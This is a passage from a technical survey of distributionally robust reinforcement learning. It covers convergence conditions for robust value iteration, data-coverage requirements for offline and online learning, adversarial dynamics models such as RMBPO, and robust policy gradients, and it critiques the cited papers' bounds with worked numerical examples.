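This is least-squares regression on worst-case targets computed from the previous weights. In the ordinary problem, the targets are linear in the weights, so a single matrix inversion gives the answer. One inversion isn't enough in the robust problem, because the distribution that attains the minimum can change from one iteration to the next. The learner still builds and inverts the feature matrix only once. Tamar and colleagues prove that the weights converge to the unique solution as the data and the number of iterations grow.

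To improve the policy, the method runs this iteration inside a second loop. The learner evaluates the current policy using features of state-action pairs, switches to the action with the highest estimated value in each state, and then evaluates the new policy.

The test problem was an American-style put option, a contract that lets its owner sell an asset at a fixed price at any time up to a deadline. The state is the current price and the time, and the only decision is whether to sell now or wait. Selling ends the problem, so it falls under the exemption for terminal states. If the condition holds for a policy that never sells, it holds for every policy, so the learner can gather all its data without selling and reuse it for each policy it evaluates.

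In each experiment, Tamar and colleagues generated price histories in which the price rose or fell by a fixed factor at each step. They estimated the probability of a rise and a confidence interval around it. The robust learner used the whole interval, while the nominal learner used only the estimate. Both approximated the value of waiting with radial basis functions, smooth bumps centred at different prices and times. Averaged over 200 experiments on the true price model, the robust policy earned more than the nominal one at the lower percentiles of payoff and less at the higher ones. The difference grew with the uncertainty in the estimate.

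The structure of the problem makes the condition independent of the policy, but the confidence interval still has to be narrow. If 50 of 100 observed price moves were rises, the 95% interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.60, and the condition requires a discount per step below about 0.83. Meeting the condition at a discount of 0.99 would require roughly 38,000 observed moves, again with half of them rises.

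### How small the radius has to be

Zhou and colleagues translate the requirement into limits on the radius of their own two uncertainty sets. Double sampling with two successors lets the adversary raise each sample's weight from 0.5 to at most $0.5+\delta$. No probability can then grow by a factor of more than $1+2\delta$, so the dominance condition holds if

$$\delta < \frac{1-\gamma}{2\gamma}.$$

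At a discount of 0.99, the limit is about 0.005, compared with the 1/6 used in MuJoCo. With $m$ successors, the limit is $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma mC)$, where $C$ bounds the change in any sample's weight per unit of radius.

The metric-based set needs a different argument, because its relaxed form allows negative probabilities. Its backup is the ordinary one minus $\gamma\rho\lVert w_{2:d}\rVert_2$. Changing the weights changes this penalty by at most $\gamma\rho$ times the length of the change, and the learner can bound that length by the change in the fitted values. Zhou and colleagues obtain a contraction for

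$$\rho < \lambda_{\min}\,\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Phi^\top D\Phi$, and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the state weights $d$. This eigenvalue is small when some features nearly duplicate others. In the recurring example, with a constant feature and an indicator for the good state, and with state weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it is about 0.094. At $\gamma=0.9$ the limit is then about 0.010, a tenth of the radius used there. The proof leaves some slack, since the square root of $\lambda_{\min}$ would do in place of $\lambda_{\min}$ itself. That raises the limit to about 0.034.

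When either set yields a contraction, the corresponding temporal-difference method has a finite-time guarantee. With a step size proportional to $1/k$ at update $k$, the mean squared error of its weights falls roughly as $1/K$ after $K$ updates.

No similar limit exists for f-divergence balls, which include KL, chi-square and total variation balls. Zhou and colleagues prove that for every radius, however small, some well-behaved nominal model violates the dominance condition. They give one state-action pair a next state with a tiny probability $\alpha$ and let the adversary raise it to $\alpha/\gamma$. This change breaks the condition however small $\alpha$ is, but its divergence falls to zero as $\alpha$ does, so the ball contains it once $\alpha$ is small enough.

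For a chi-square ball at $\gamma=0.99$, the required change for a next state with probability $\alpha$ has a divergence of only $0.000102\,\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. A radius of 0.0001 therefore breaks the condition for any next state with probability below about 0.49. A finite model with no zero probabilities has a safe radius, but that radius is about $10^{-7}$ if the rarest transition has probability 0.001.

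### Stability beyond the conditions

These conditions are all sufficient for stability, but none is necessary. In the two-state example, dominance requires the second state's worst-case probability, $0.1+0.9R$, to stay below $0.1/0.99$. This limits $R$ to about 0.0011, yet the iteration converges for $R$ up to 0.104, more than 90 times that limit.

The example also leaves out a constant feature, which most linear critics and neural networks have. Adding one makes uniform contamination stable at any $R$, provided the task never ends and the data come from the policy being evaluated. The term $\gamma R\min V$ is the same in every state, so after projection it affects only the bias weight. The other weights follow the ordinary recursion with discount $\gamma(1-R)$, which converges, and the bias then converges at rate $\gamma$. The metric-based penalty is stable at any radius for the same reason.

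These sets are too simple to be of much use, as discussed earlier. When the worst case depends on the current state and action, a bias weight cannot represent its effect.

### Averaging and least squares

One remedy is to use an averager, which computes each state's value as a fixed weighted average of the values at stored points, as grid interpolation and nearest-neighbour methods do. Averaging cannot increase the largest difference between two value functions, so Tamar and colleagues note that applying the robust backup and then averaging is a contraction in the maximum norm, even without the dominance condition. If $V^\pi$ is the true robust value and $\Pi$ is the averager, the largest error of the fixed point is at most $\lVert\Pi V^\pi-V^\pi\rVert_\infty/(1-\gamma)$.

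In the two-state example, an averager that groups both states would multiply their common value by 0.99 in each round, whatever $R$ is. But neural networks are not averagers, and averagers cannot extrapolate beyond their stored points. The number of points they need also grows quickly with the dimension of the state.

Robust least-squares policy iteration, which Badrinath and Kalathil proposed in 2021, reuses a batch of stored transitions to evaluate each new policy by regression. It uses data efficiently but does not remove the instability. Mandal and colleagues group its guarantee with those that assume transition dominance or a related restriction on the discount factor.

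Wang and Zou raise another objection, which also applies to Roy and colleagues' method. Both methods avoid estimating the nominal probabilities by describing the uncertainty as a set of shifts $U$ to add to them. The learner cannot tell which shifts would make some probability negative, so it uses a larger proxy set that allows such shifts. Wang and Zou consider this relaxation too pessimistic and point out that it imposes a strict condition on the discount factor.

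With linear features, Roy and colleagues' condition is $\beta^2+\gamma^2\kappa^2 < 1/2$, where $\kappa$ measures how far the proxy set extends beyond the true one. Since $\beta$ is at least $\gamma$, this rules out every discount above about 0.71. Part of the restriction comes from a loose inequality in the proof. Using the triangle inequality instead gives the milder condition $\beta+\gamma\kappa<1$, but at $\gamma=0.99$ this still requires $\kappa$ to be below about 0.01.

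### Descending the projected error

Repeated backups can overshoot because each one jumps to a new set of weights without checking whether the error has fallen. Gradient temporal-difference methods define a loss and reduce it in small steps. Roy and colleagues use the mean squared robust projected Bellman error,

$$J(w) = \lVert V_w - \Pi T^\pi V_w\rVert_d^2 = \mathbb E[\delta\phi]^\top\,\mathbb E[\phi\phi^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb E[\delta\phi],$$

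where $\phi$ is the feature vector of the current state. The robust temporal-difference error is $\delta = r+\gamma V_w(s')+\gamma m(w)-V_w(s)$, and $m(w)$ is the lowest change in expected value that a shift in $U$ can cause.

The gradient of $J$ contains a product of expectations, which a single transition cannot estimate without bias. A second set of weights $u$ therefore tracks $\mathbb E[\phi\phi^\top]^{-1}\mathbb E[\delta\phi]$ with larger steps. In the version called robust GTD2, each transition triggers the updates

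$$u \leftarrow u + b_k(\delta-\phi^\top u)\,\phi, \qquad w \leftarrow w + a_k\big(\phi-\gamma\phi'-\gamma\nabla m(w)\big)(\phi^\top u),$$

where $\phi'$ is the feature vector of the next state and $a_k/b_k$ goes to zero. A variant called robust TDC rearranges the second update so that it resembles ordinary temporal-difference learning with a correction. For smooth non-linear approximators, Roy and colleagues project onto the plane tangent to the set of representable functions, add a term with second derivatives, and keep the weights inside a bounded region.

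These methods drop the dominance condition, but their guarantee is weaker. Roy and colleagues prove convergence only to the stable equilibria of the gradient flow, which may be local minima with positive error. They also assume that $U$ is the same for every state-action pair. This makes $m(w)$ the same for every pair, so, like a uniform penalty, it does not change which action is best in a continuing task.

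Wang and Zou apply the same idea to R-contamination and keep the set centred on the nominal model. The minimum over states has a kink wherever the lowest-value state changes, so they replace it with a smooth approximation before taking gradients. Their robust TDC algorithm converges to stationary points for every discount factor, at the same rate as ordinary TDC up to a constant factor. In their experiments, it converged much faster than ordinary TDC, which sometimes diverged. The convergence result applies only to evaluating a given policy, not to finding the best one.

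A small loss does not guarantee accurate values either. In the two-state example at $R=0.2$, the loss for negative weights is about $1.3\,(0.072w)^2$, so gradient descent moves towards the correct answer of zero, whereas repeated backups diverge. But at $R\approx 0.104$ the update factor is exactly 1, so the loss is zero at every negative weight, and gradient descent would stay at any of them, however far from zero. Tamar and colleagues did not pursue such methods because little can be said about the solution once the operator no longer contracts.

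### Freezing the target

Mandal and colleagues avoid both the dominance condition and the restriction to policy evaluation by changing how the proof accounts for projection. Their blockwise algorithm computes every target in block $t$ from a frozen copy $Q_t$ of the action values. Clipping keeps these values between $-1/(1-\gamma)$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$, the possible range when rewards lie between −1 and 1.

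If $T$ is the exact robust Bellman operator and $Q^*$ its fixed point, the error after one block satisfies

$$\lVert Q_{t+1}-Q^*\rVert_\infty \le e_t + \mathcal E_Q + \gamma\,\lVert Q_t-Q^*\rVert_\infty .$$

Here $e_t$ is the error from target estimation and regression within the block. The term $\mathcal E_Q$ is the largest gap between an exact backup $TQ$ and its clipped projection, over all action-value functions the learner can represent. The last term requires only that $T$ contract in the maximum norm, which it does for every discount below 1. Projection adds an error to each block, but it is not part of the operator that has to contract. Over many blocks, the errors add up to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the error of one block.

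The choice of norm matters as much as freezing the targets. Zhou and colleagues also analyse repeated regression on fixed targets, for general function classes with double sampling. Their proof tracks the error in the weighted norm, so it still requires the limit on the radius.

With enough data, a frozen-target block carries out one projected backup, so freezing the target cannot make the two-state example converge to the true values, which are both zero. In this example, a chi-square ball of radius 0.36 gives the adversary the same power as contamination of 0.2. The weight starts at −1 and still grows in magnitude by 7% per block until clipping at −100 stops it. The two values then settle at about −59 and −100.

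This is consistent with the theorem. At these values the clipped projection differs from the exact backup by about 30 in the second state, so $\mathcal E_Q$ is at least 30 and the bound allows an error of 3,000. The features here represent $Q^*$ perfectly, but Mandal and colleagues warn that this does not make $\mathcal E_Q$ zero. The features must also fit the backups of other functions that may arise during learning.

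If the function classes are accurate enough, a trajectory of order $\epsilon^{-6}$ transitions, up to logarithmic factors, is sufficient for an expected error of $\epsilon$. Halving the target error therefore multiplies this length by about 64. The exponent comes from the floor on the scale variable, which has to shrink in proportion to $\epsilon$. Sample gradients grow as the inverse square of the floor, and averaging out their noise takes about $\epsilon^{-6}$ transitions per block. The regression for $Q$ needs only about $\epsilon^{-4}$.

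This result still assumes that the data cover every state-action pair and that no features are redundant. The combined approximation and floor errors must also stay below $(1-\gamma)\epsilon/4$. The greedy policy can lose up to $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the error in $Q$, so at a discount of 0.99, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 requires $\epsilon=0.005$. The combined errors must then be below about 0.00001, even though values range from −100 to 100. The theorem shows that learning can succeed at any discount, but its numbers are of little use for sizing a real training run.

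### Target networks

Deep Q-learning computes next-state values with a target network, a copy of the value network that it refreshes only occasionally. Between refreshes, learning is ordinary regression on fixed targets, so an error in the current fit cannot immediately affect them. The same is true of robust targets. The analysis of how errors accumulate across refreshes also applies to robust targets, provided that each regression comes uniformly close to the exact robust backup.

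Neural network training gives no such assurance. Gradient descent reduces the average error over stored transitions, but the bound depends on the largest error over all state-action pairs, including those the data rarely cover. The features also change during training, so there is no fixed projection whose error we could bound in advance. Mandal and colleagues say the theorem does not cover their pendulum network, because it uses learned features, replayed data and non-convex auxiliary networks.

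A target network can also make divergence harder to notice. If the learner in the two-state example refreshed its target every 1,000 gradient steps and fitted it fully each time, the weight would take about 10,000 steps to double and 100,000 to grow a thousandfold. In a short run, falling values would look like the pessimism expected of a robust method. Clipping targets to the known range of returns limits the damage and has almost no downside, and many values at the lower limit are a warning sign of divergence.

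## Obtaining data that covers the worst case

The stability results in the previous section assume that the data cover the relevant states. This is especially hard to ensure in robust learning, because the worst-case dynamics may lead to states that are rare under the nominal model.

### Four kinds of access

The way a learner gets its data determines which of the earlier estimators it can use.

| Access | What the learner can do | Suitable estimators |
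|---|---|---|
| Resettable simulator | Return to any state and draw several next states | All of them, including double sampling and multilevel Monte Carlo |
| One continuing trajectory | Choose actions, but see one next state per visit | Moment tracking, shared dual functions, R-contamination |
| Fixed log | Reuse stored transitions, with no choice of actions | Shared dual functions, or next states from a learned model |
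| Online exploration | Choose a new policy for each episode | As for one trajectory, plus a choice of where to explore |

A resettable simulator also helps with coverage, since the learner can start episodes in states it would otherwise rarely reach. This requires identifying those states first, and a real robot cannot be reset this way.

On a single trajectory, the frequency of visits to the rarest state-action pair limits how fast an agent can learn. *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee and Tsukamoto, 2026) uses a bound for robust Q-learning under R-contamination in which the number of steps grows as $1/\mu_{\min}$, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the visiting frequency of the rarest pair. On a 13 × 13 grid with four moves per cell, visiting every pair equally often gives $\mu_{\min} = 1/676$. If the agent visits one pair only once in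 a million steps, the bound is about 1,500 times larger.

Their own contribution is a better starting point for robust Q-learning. They fine-tune BERT, a pretrained transformer that encodes text, to predict a maze's table of optimal action values from a description of the maze. Robust Q-learning converged much faster from this table than from a table of zeros. BERT is fine-tuned on datasets of 30,000 solved examples, so its predictions use knowledge from other mazes to inform the values of unvisited states. This does not change how the bound depends on $\mu_{\min}$, and the learning still uses a table.

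### What nominal data cannot show

Suppose a robot follows a path beside a ditch, and the simulator never puts it in the ditch. The path is worth 10. The ditch is worth 9 if the robot can climb out and 0 if it can't. The nominal data are the same in both cases, so no estimator can tell them apart. But a total-variation ball of radius 0.1 lets the adversary move 0.1 of the probability to the ditch, so the worst-case mean is 9.9 if the robot can climb out and 9 if it can't.

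If the robot has a tiny nominal probability of falling into the ditch, it will eventually learn the ditch's value from the data, but slowly. At one fall per million steps, a log of a million steps has a 37% chance of containing no falls.

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* therefore assumes that no model in the uncertainty set allows a next state that is impossible under the nominal model. It cites earlier work showing that, without this assumption, online learning can require exponentially many samples. KL and chi-square balls satisfy the assumption automatically, but total-variation balls need an additional condition.

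### How plausible is a fail state?

For total-variation balls, Panaganti and colleagues fill this gap by assuming the fail state described earlier, which gives no reward and which the agent cannot leave. If rewards are never negative, no state has a lower value, so it is optimal for the adversary to send all the probability it controls there. The learner already knows that this state's value is zero, so it needs no data about it.

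The assumption also solves the coverage problem for the other states. The worst-case dynamics either leave the nominal probability of moving to each of these states unchanged or shift some of it to the fail state, so a given policy visits them no more often than it does under the nominal model.

Panaganti and colleagues argue that fail states are natural, and give the example of a robot that collapses and cannot get up. This assumption fits CartPole and Hopper, where a fall ends the episode and most rewards are positive. It fits HalfCheetah less well, because the simulated robot can keep moving after it flips and can earn negative rewards.

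The maze experiments of Banerjee and Tsukamoto show how negative rewards cause trouble. The reward is -0.1 for a step into a free cell, -100 for leaving the maze, and 5 for reaching the goal. A dead end with zero reward would therefore be better than wandering forever. They point out that rescaling can bring all rewards into the range from 0 to 1, which is harmless in a task that never ends. But if reaching the goal ended the episode, rescaling would make endless wandering worth more than stepping onto the goal, about 3.2 compared with 1 at their discount factor of 0.7.

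Even where a fail state exists, an adversary that relies on it is crude. A car may recover from a skid, but the adversary always chooses a total loss over a skid, so the learner has no incentive to practise recovery.

### Guarantees for a fixed log

Robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI), the method with a trained dual network, has a guarantee based on how well the log covers the nominal model. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of each state-action pair in the log, and let $\nu(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that some policy spends there under the nominal model. Panaganti and colleagues require

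$$\frac{\nu(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le \sqrt C$$

for every pair and every policy. If a room lies behind ten choices between two doors, and the log comes from a policy that chooses at random, the ratio is 1,024 for a policy that heads straight there. The coefficient $C$ is then above a million.

With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the policy after $K$ rounds loses at most

$$\frac{\gamma^K}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\sqrt C\,(\sqrt{6\varepsilon_c}+\gamma\varepsilon_{\text{dual}})}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{16}{\rho(1-\gamma)^3}\sqrt{\frac{18\,C\log(2|\mathcal F||\mathcal G|/\delta)}{N}}$$

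in worst-case return compared with the optimal robust policy. Here $N$ is the number of logged transitions, and $\mathcal F$ and $\mathcal G$ are the classes of value and dual functions. The error $\varepsilon_c$ measures how badly $\mathcal F$ fits the robust backups of its own members, and $\varepsilon_{\text{dual}}$ measures how far $\mathcal G$ falls short of the best dual function.

The statistical error in the bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, but an engineer cannot use the bound to decide how much data to collect. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\rho = 0.5$, a million transitions, perfect coverage ($C=1$) and a logarithm of only 10, the last term is about 430,000, although no return can exceed 100.

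For their experiments, Panaganti and colleagues built RFQI on batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), a neural method that keeps the policy close to the logged actions. The CartPole log held 100,000 transitions from a trained policy that acted randomly 30% of the time. When a random action replaced the chosen one 40% of the time, RFQI earned 75% more reward than its non-robust counterpart. In Hopper, with a million logged transitions and a foot-joint stiffness of 15, RFQI earned about 3,200 and the non-robust version about 1,400. RFQI did no better than the non-robust version when they changed Hopper's actuator range or thigh stiffness, or HalfCheetah's joint damping or friction. They suspect that the logs were not representative for these parameters.

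The stated objective seems unlikely to explain the gains. These simulators are deterministic, so with a fail state the total-variation backup reduces to $r+\gamma(1-\rho)V(s')$. The radius that worked best on CartPole and Hopper was 0.5, which gives an effective discount factor of 0.495. A reward ten steps away then keeps less than 0.1% of its value. The policy may have learned to walk well despite this heavy discounting because the BCQ component steers it towards actions that already worked.

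### Double pessimism

Covering every policy is a heavy demand when only one good policy is needed. Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with partial coverage. Their method fits a transition model to the log by maximum likelihood and keeps a confidence region $\hat{\mathcal P}$ of models that make similar predictions on the logged pairs. It then scores each policy by

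$$J(\pi) = \min_{P\in\hat{\mathcal P}}\;\min_{\tilde P\in\mathcal U(P)} V^\pi_{\tilde P},$$

where $\mathcal U(P)$ is the uncertainty set around $P$, and picks the policy with the highest score. The outer minimum guards against errors from limited data, and the inner one against changes in the dynamics.

Let $V(\pi)$ be the true robust value, $\pi^*$ the optimal robust policy and $\hat\pi$ the chosen one. If the region contains the true nominal model, $J(\hat\pi)$ cannot exceed $V(\hat\pi)$. Since $\hat\pi$ has the highest score,

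$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi) \le V(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi) \le V(\pi^*)-J(\pi^*).$$

The loss therefore depends only on how accurately the method scores $\pi^*$. The method may score other policies too low if they visit state-action pairs missing from the data, but this does not increase the loss.

The log must still cover $\pi^*$ under every model in the uncertainty set. Blanchet and colleagues measure this by the mean squared ratio between how often $\pi^*$ visits state-action pairs under a model and how often those pairs appear in the log. Their coefficient $C^*$ is the largest value of this quantity over all models in the set and all time steps. For a total-variation ball, the loss is of order $H^2\sqrt{C^*/n}$ for $n$ trajectories of $H$ steps, apart from a factor for the complexity of the model class. For a KL ball, this is also multiplied by $e^{H/\lambda}/\rho$, where $\lambda$ is a lower bound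 on the dual variable. With 100 steps and $\lambda=10$, $e^{H/\lambda}$ is about 22,000.

In a continuous state space, however, $C^*$ is infinite for both balls. Suppose the log comes from $\pi^*$ itself and the KL radius is 0.1. The adversary can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million region to about 1.2%, which makes the coefficient at least 140. It can raise the probability of a one-in-a-trillion region to about 0.47%, which makes the coefficient at least 22 million. A continuous space always has smaller regions, so the coefficient has no upper bound. The condition is probably stronger than necessary, since an adversary gains nothing by sending the system to a harmless region. But as written, it excludes the continuous-state problems that the kernel and neural-network versions of the theory are meant to cover.

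The neural version uses a two-layer network as the transition model, and the network's weights stay near their starting values. The algorithm also treats the search over policies and models as a single exact optimisation. The algorithm is a theoretical construction, whereas RFQI and DR-SAC run with ordinary neural networks.

### Exploring the nominal environment

An online learner can collect data that an offline dataset lacks. *Model-Free Robust $\phi$-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data* combines exploration with an offline dataset, but its guarantee still includes a coverage coefficient for that dataset. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* uses no offline data and replaces the coverage coefficient with a measure of how many different mistakes the learner can make.

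Its algorithm, RFL-$\phi$, keeps every value function that fits the robust Bellman equation on past data almost as well as the best-fitting one. In each episode, it picks the most optimistic of these functions, follows its policy in the nominal environment, and uses the new data to narrow the set. One next state per visit is enough because the dual has two variables per state-action pair, which keeps the expectation linear.

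The mistakes in question are robust Bellman residuals, $\xi = f_h - T f_{h+1}$, where $f_h$ is a candidate value function at step $h$. A new distribution $\mu$ over state-action pairs is $\epsilon$-dependent on earlier ones $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n$ if every possible residual satisfies

$$|\mathbb E_\mu \xi| \le \epsilon + \Big(\sum_{i=1}^n (\mathbb E_{\mu_i}\xi)^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

In that case, a function with small average errors on the old distributions cannot have a large average error on the new one. The robust Bellman–eluder dimension $d$ is the length of the longest sequence in which every distribution is independent of its predecessors, at some common scale above $\epsilon$. Roughly, it counts how many times new data can reveal a large error that earlier data did not. In the tabular case, $d$ is at most on the order of the number of state-action pairs, and for suitable linear problems it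 is close to the number of features.

Robust regret adds up, over $K$ episodes, the gap in worst-case value between the optimal robust policy and the policy used. The paper's bound, up to logarithmic factors, is

$$\sum_{k=1}^K \big[V^*(s_1)-V^{\pi_k}(s_1)\big] \lesssim \sqrt{d H^2 B^2 K} + \varepsilon_{\text{dual}},$$

where $B$ bounds the dual loss. The average regret per episode would then fall as $1/\sqrt K$, whatever the number of states.

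One step of the proof bounds robust regret by Bellman errors averaged under the nominal dynamics, and this bound fails for chi-square balls. Suppose a safe action guarantees a final reward of 0.985, while a risky one gives a reward of 1 with nominal probability 0.99 and otherwise leads to a failure state that gives no reward. A chi-square ball of radius 0.04 lets the adversary raise the failure probability to about 0.03, so the risky action is worth only 0.97. A learner that wrongly values the failure state at 1 chooses the risky action and incurs a regret of 0.015, although its average error under the nominal dynamics is only 0.01. The ratio of regret to average error grows as failures become rarer, so the bound needs a coverage factor after all. A total-variation ball with a fail state largely avoids this problem, because the adversary never makes any other state more common.

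The KL result has a more obvious defect. Its sample requirement is proportional to $\rho^2$, so it implies that no data is needed at a radius of zero, where the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning.

The neural version drops the set of plausible value functions and explores by taking random actions. In the paper's CartPole tests, its return over three seeds was roughly 30–60% higher than deep Q-learning's under moderate action noise. The correct robust target is $r-\gamma D$, where $D=(g-V(s'))_+-(1-\rho)g$, but the printed algorithm uses $r+\gamma[V(s')+D]$ and trains the dual network $g$ to bring $D$ close to zero. Setting $g=0$ makes $D$ zero, which reduces the printed target to the ordinary Q-learning target. If the code matches the printed algorithm, the total-variation backup cannot explain the gains.

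### Training the dynamics model as an adversary

A learned model can generate transitions that the nominal environment rarely or never produces. *Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model* adds this idea to MBPO, which trains a soft actor-critic policy on short rollouts from a learned model. The resulting algorithm, RMBPO, needs neither a resettable simulator nor adjustable physics.

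RMBPO first fits a network $p_\theta$ that predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next state and reward. An auxiliary network $g_\psi$ takes this prediction, along with the state and action, and outputs an altered Gaussian. Its training in effect minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(g_\psi\,\Vert\,p_\theta) + \omega\,\mathbb E_{g_\psi}\big[r+\gamma V(s')\big],$$

so it looks for bad outcomes while staying close to the fitted model. The policy then trains on rollouts from $g_\psi$, and the models and policy take turns to update.

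The weight $\omega$ replaces a fixed radius, so the size of the perturbation varies from state to state. If the value changes linearly with a scalar next state, the best altered Gaussian shifts the mean by an amount proportional to $\omega\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the predicted standard deviation. Halving the predicted noise cuts the shift to a quarter, whereas under a fixed KL radius it would cut the shift to a half. The small amount of action noise that RMBPO adds to the simulator therefore matters even more.

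The rollouts start from states in the real data but can drift into regions the data does not cover. Both networks extrapolate in those regions, without real transitions to correct them. The method gives the policy practice in unfamiliar states, but it cannot determine whether the robot in the earlier example can climb out of the ditch.

The experiments compared RMBPO with MBPO over three seeds, varying the pendulum's mass in one task and the torso mass and friction in Hopper and Walker2d. RMBPO did better in most tests, both on average and at the lower end of the confidence interval. Its results often fell between those of non-robust methods and those of RARL, whose adversary can disturb the simulator itself during training. In Hopper, the auxiliary model made the torso rotate faster, slowed the thigh and leg joints, and reduced forward speed. These changes grew with $\omega$ and make the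 robot harder to control, as expected from a pessimistic model.

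## Updating the policy with robust policy gradients

A learner with good worst-case value estimates can pick the best action in each state when there are only a few discrete actions. A robot with continuous torques needs a separate policy, which most algorithms improve by gradient steps. The ordinary policy gradient points in the wrong direction for improving the worst-case return, because it is the gradient of the return under one fixed model.

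### What changes in the gradient

Let $J_P(\theta)$ be the return of a policy with parameters $\theta$ under the model $P$. The robust return is $J(\theta) = \min_P J_P(\theta)$, and $P_\theta$ is the model that attains the minimum. A small change in $\theta$ may also change the worst model, but this adds nothing to the slope. $P_\theta$ already minimises the return, so a small move away from it within the set has no first-order benefit for the adversary. If the worst model is unique, the gradient is therefore the ordinary formula evaluated at that model:

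$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb E_{\pi_\theta,\,P_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,Q(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $Q$ is the robust action value.

Using robust action values instead of ordinary ones can reverse the policy's preference between actions. In the first worked example, the update moves the policy towards the gamble with ordinary action values and towards the safe action with robust ones.

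The robust gradient also weights states differently, because its expectation is over states visited under the worst-case dynamics. Suppose that from either of two states, the system moves to the good state with probability 0.8 in the simulator and 0.7 in the worst case. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a start in the good state, the discounted number of visits is 8.2 to the good state and 1.8 to the bad one in the simulator, but 7.3 and 2.7 in the worst case. Suppose also that the policy cannot tell the states apart, and that one action earns 1 more than the other in the good state but 3.5 less in the bad state. The action's total advantage is then $8.2 - 1.8\times 3.5 = 1.9$ with simulator visits, but $7.3 - 2.7\times 3.5 = -2.15$ with worst-case visits. Weighting states by simulator visits would therefore favour the wrong action, even with a perfect robust critic.

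The weights cause a problem when states share parameters, as they do in a neural network. If each state had its own parameters, the weights would affect only how fast the decision in each state improved.

The robust return also has kinks where two models tie for worst. In the coin-toss example from the first section, a stationary policy that picks the first action with probability $x$ has a worst-case return of about $4.74\min(x, 1-x)$. The slope is 4.74 below $x=0.5$ and −4.74 above it. Because the slope does not shrink near the optimum, gradient ascent with a fixed step size would keep jumping back and forth across the peak.

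### The gradient for R-contamination

In their 2022 paper, Wang and Zou derived the robust gradient for R-contamination. In terms of rewards, it is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = B(\text{start}) + \frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\,B(s_\theta),$$

$$B(s) = \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \big(\gamma(1-R)\big)^t \sum_a \nabla\pi_\theta(a|s_t)\,Q(s_t,a)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big].$$

Here $s_\theta$ is the state with the lowest robust value, $B(\text{start})$ averages $B$ over the starting states, and the expectation uses the nominal dynamics.

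The first term covers the part of an episode before the adversary first intervenes. At each step, the nominal dynamics continue with probability $1-R$, so the discount factor is $\gamma(1-R)$. With probability $R$, the adversary moves the system to $s_\theta$, and the policy continues from there. The second term covers these restarts, whose expected discounted number is $\gamma R/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R = 0.1$, this number is 9.9, so the worst state counts almost ten times as much as the original start.

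This gradient has the correct worst-case state weights even though all the samples come from the nominal simulator. The learner only needs to find $s_\theta$ and start episodes there. Few other uncertainty sets allow such a simple correction.

The formula also shows how this gradient differs from lowering the discount factor. If $V_{\text{short}}$ is the policy's nominal value under the discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$, the robust return is the average of $V_{\text{short}}$ over starting states plus $\gamma R/(1-\gamma)$ times its lowest value. A table policy can maximise the average and the lowest value at once, so its optimum is the short-discount policy described earlier, but a small network may have to trade one against the other.

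Wang and Zou identified a mistake in a gradient that Russel and colleagues derived in 2020 for constrained robust problems. The derivation ignores the fact that the worst model depends on the policy, and it ends up with ordinary action values instead of robust ones. This dependence adds no separate term to the gradient, but it determines which model's action values the gradient should use.

### Smoothing and sample requirements

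For policies stored as a table of action probabilities, Wang and Zou prove that every stationary point is globally optimal if every state has a positive starting probability. A policy's gap from the optimum is at most $1/((1-\gamma)\mu_{\min})$ times a measure of the remaining slope, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest starting probability. With 1,000 equally likely states and $\gamma = 0.99$, this factor is 100,000, so the slope must be very small for the bound to be useful.

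The kinks make it hard to prove a convergence rate. As in their robust TDC algorithm, Wang and Zou therefore smooth the minimum,

$$\min_s V(s) \approx -\frac1\sigma\log\sum_s e^{-\sigma V(s)},$$

whose error is at most $\log|S|/\sigma$ for $|S|$ states. In the gradient, this replaces the single state $s_\theta$ with a weighted average that favours low-value states. They avoid the more familiar softmax average because the resulting Bellman operator might not contract.

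Getting within $\epsilon$ of the optimum requires $\sigma$ to grow as $1/\epsilon$. This increases the curvature of the smoothed objective, which requires smaller steps. The method needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-3}$ updates, compared with $\epsilon^{-2}$ in the corresponding non-robust bound.

That count assumes exact gradients. The tabular actor-critic estimates them from samples and needs a critic error of order $\epsilon^2$ at every update, which takes order $\epsilon^{-4}$ samples. Over $\epsilon^{-3}$ updates, the total is of order $\epsilon^{-7}$, so halving the target error multiplies the number of samples needed by 128.

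Wang and Zou tested the algorithm on Garnet problems, which have randomly generated transitions, and it got a higher worst-case return than ordinary policy gradient. One test had 30 states and 20 actions, with two-layer networks for the policy and critic. However, in each state of these problems, one action has a reward of 1 and all others have a reward of 0. A policy that always takes the rewarded action is optimal under any dynamics, so the robust and ordinary problems have the same solution. The experiments can show that the robust gradient learns faster, or that it improves neglected states sooner, but not that it finds a more robust optimum.

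### Solving for the worst dynamics in an inner loop

For other uncertainty sets, the learner usually has to search for the worst model. Wang, Ho and Petrik (2023), in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, do this with two nested loops. The inner loop finds a model $P_t$ that is nearly the worst for the current policy,

$$J_{P_t}(\pi_t) \le \min_{P} J_P(\pi_t) + \epsilon_t,$$

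and the outer loop takes one gradient step on the policy as if $P_t$ were fixed. The tolerance must shrink by at least the discount factor each time, $\epsilon_{t+1}\le\gamma\epsilon_t$. Early updates are therefore cheap, while later ones are accurate enough to prevent inner-loop errors from making the policy cycle.

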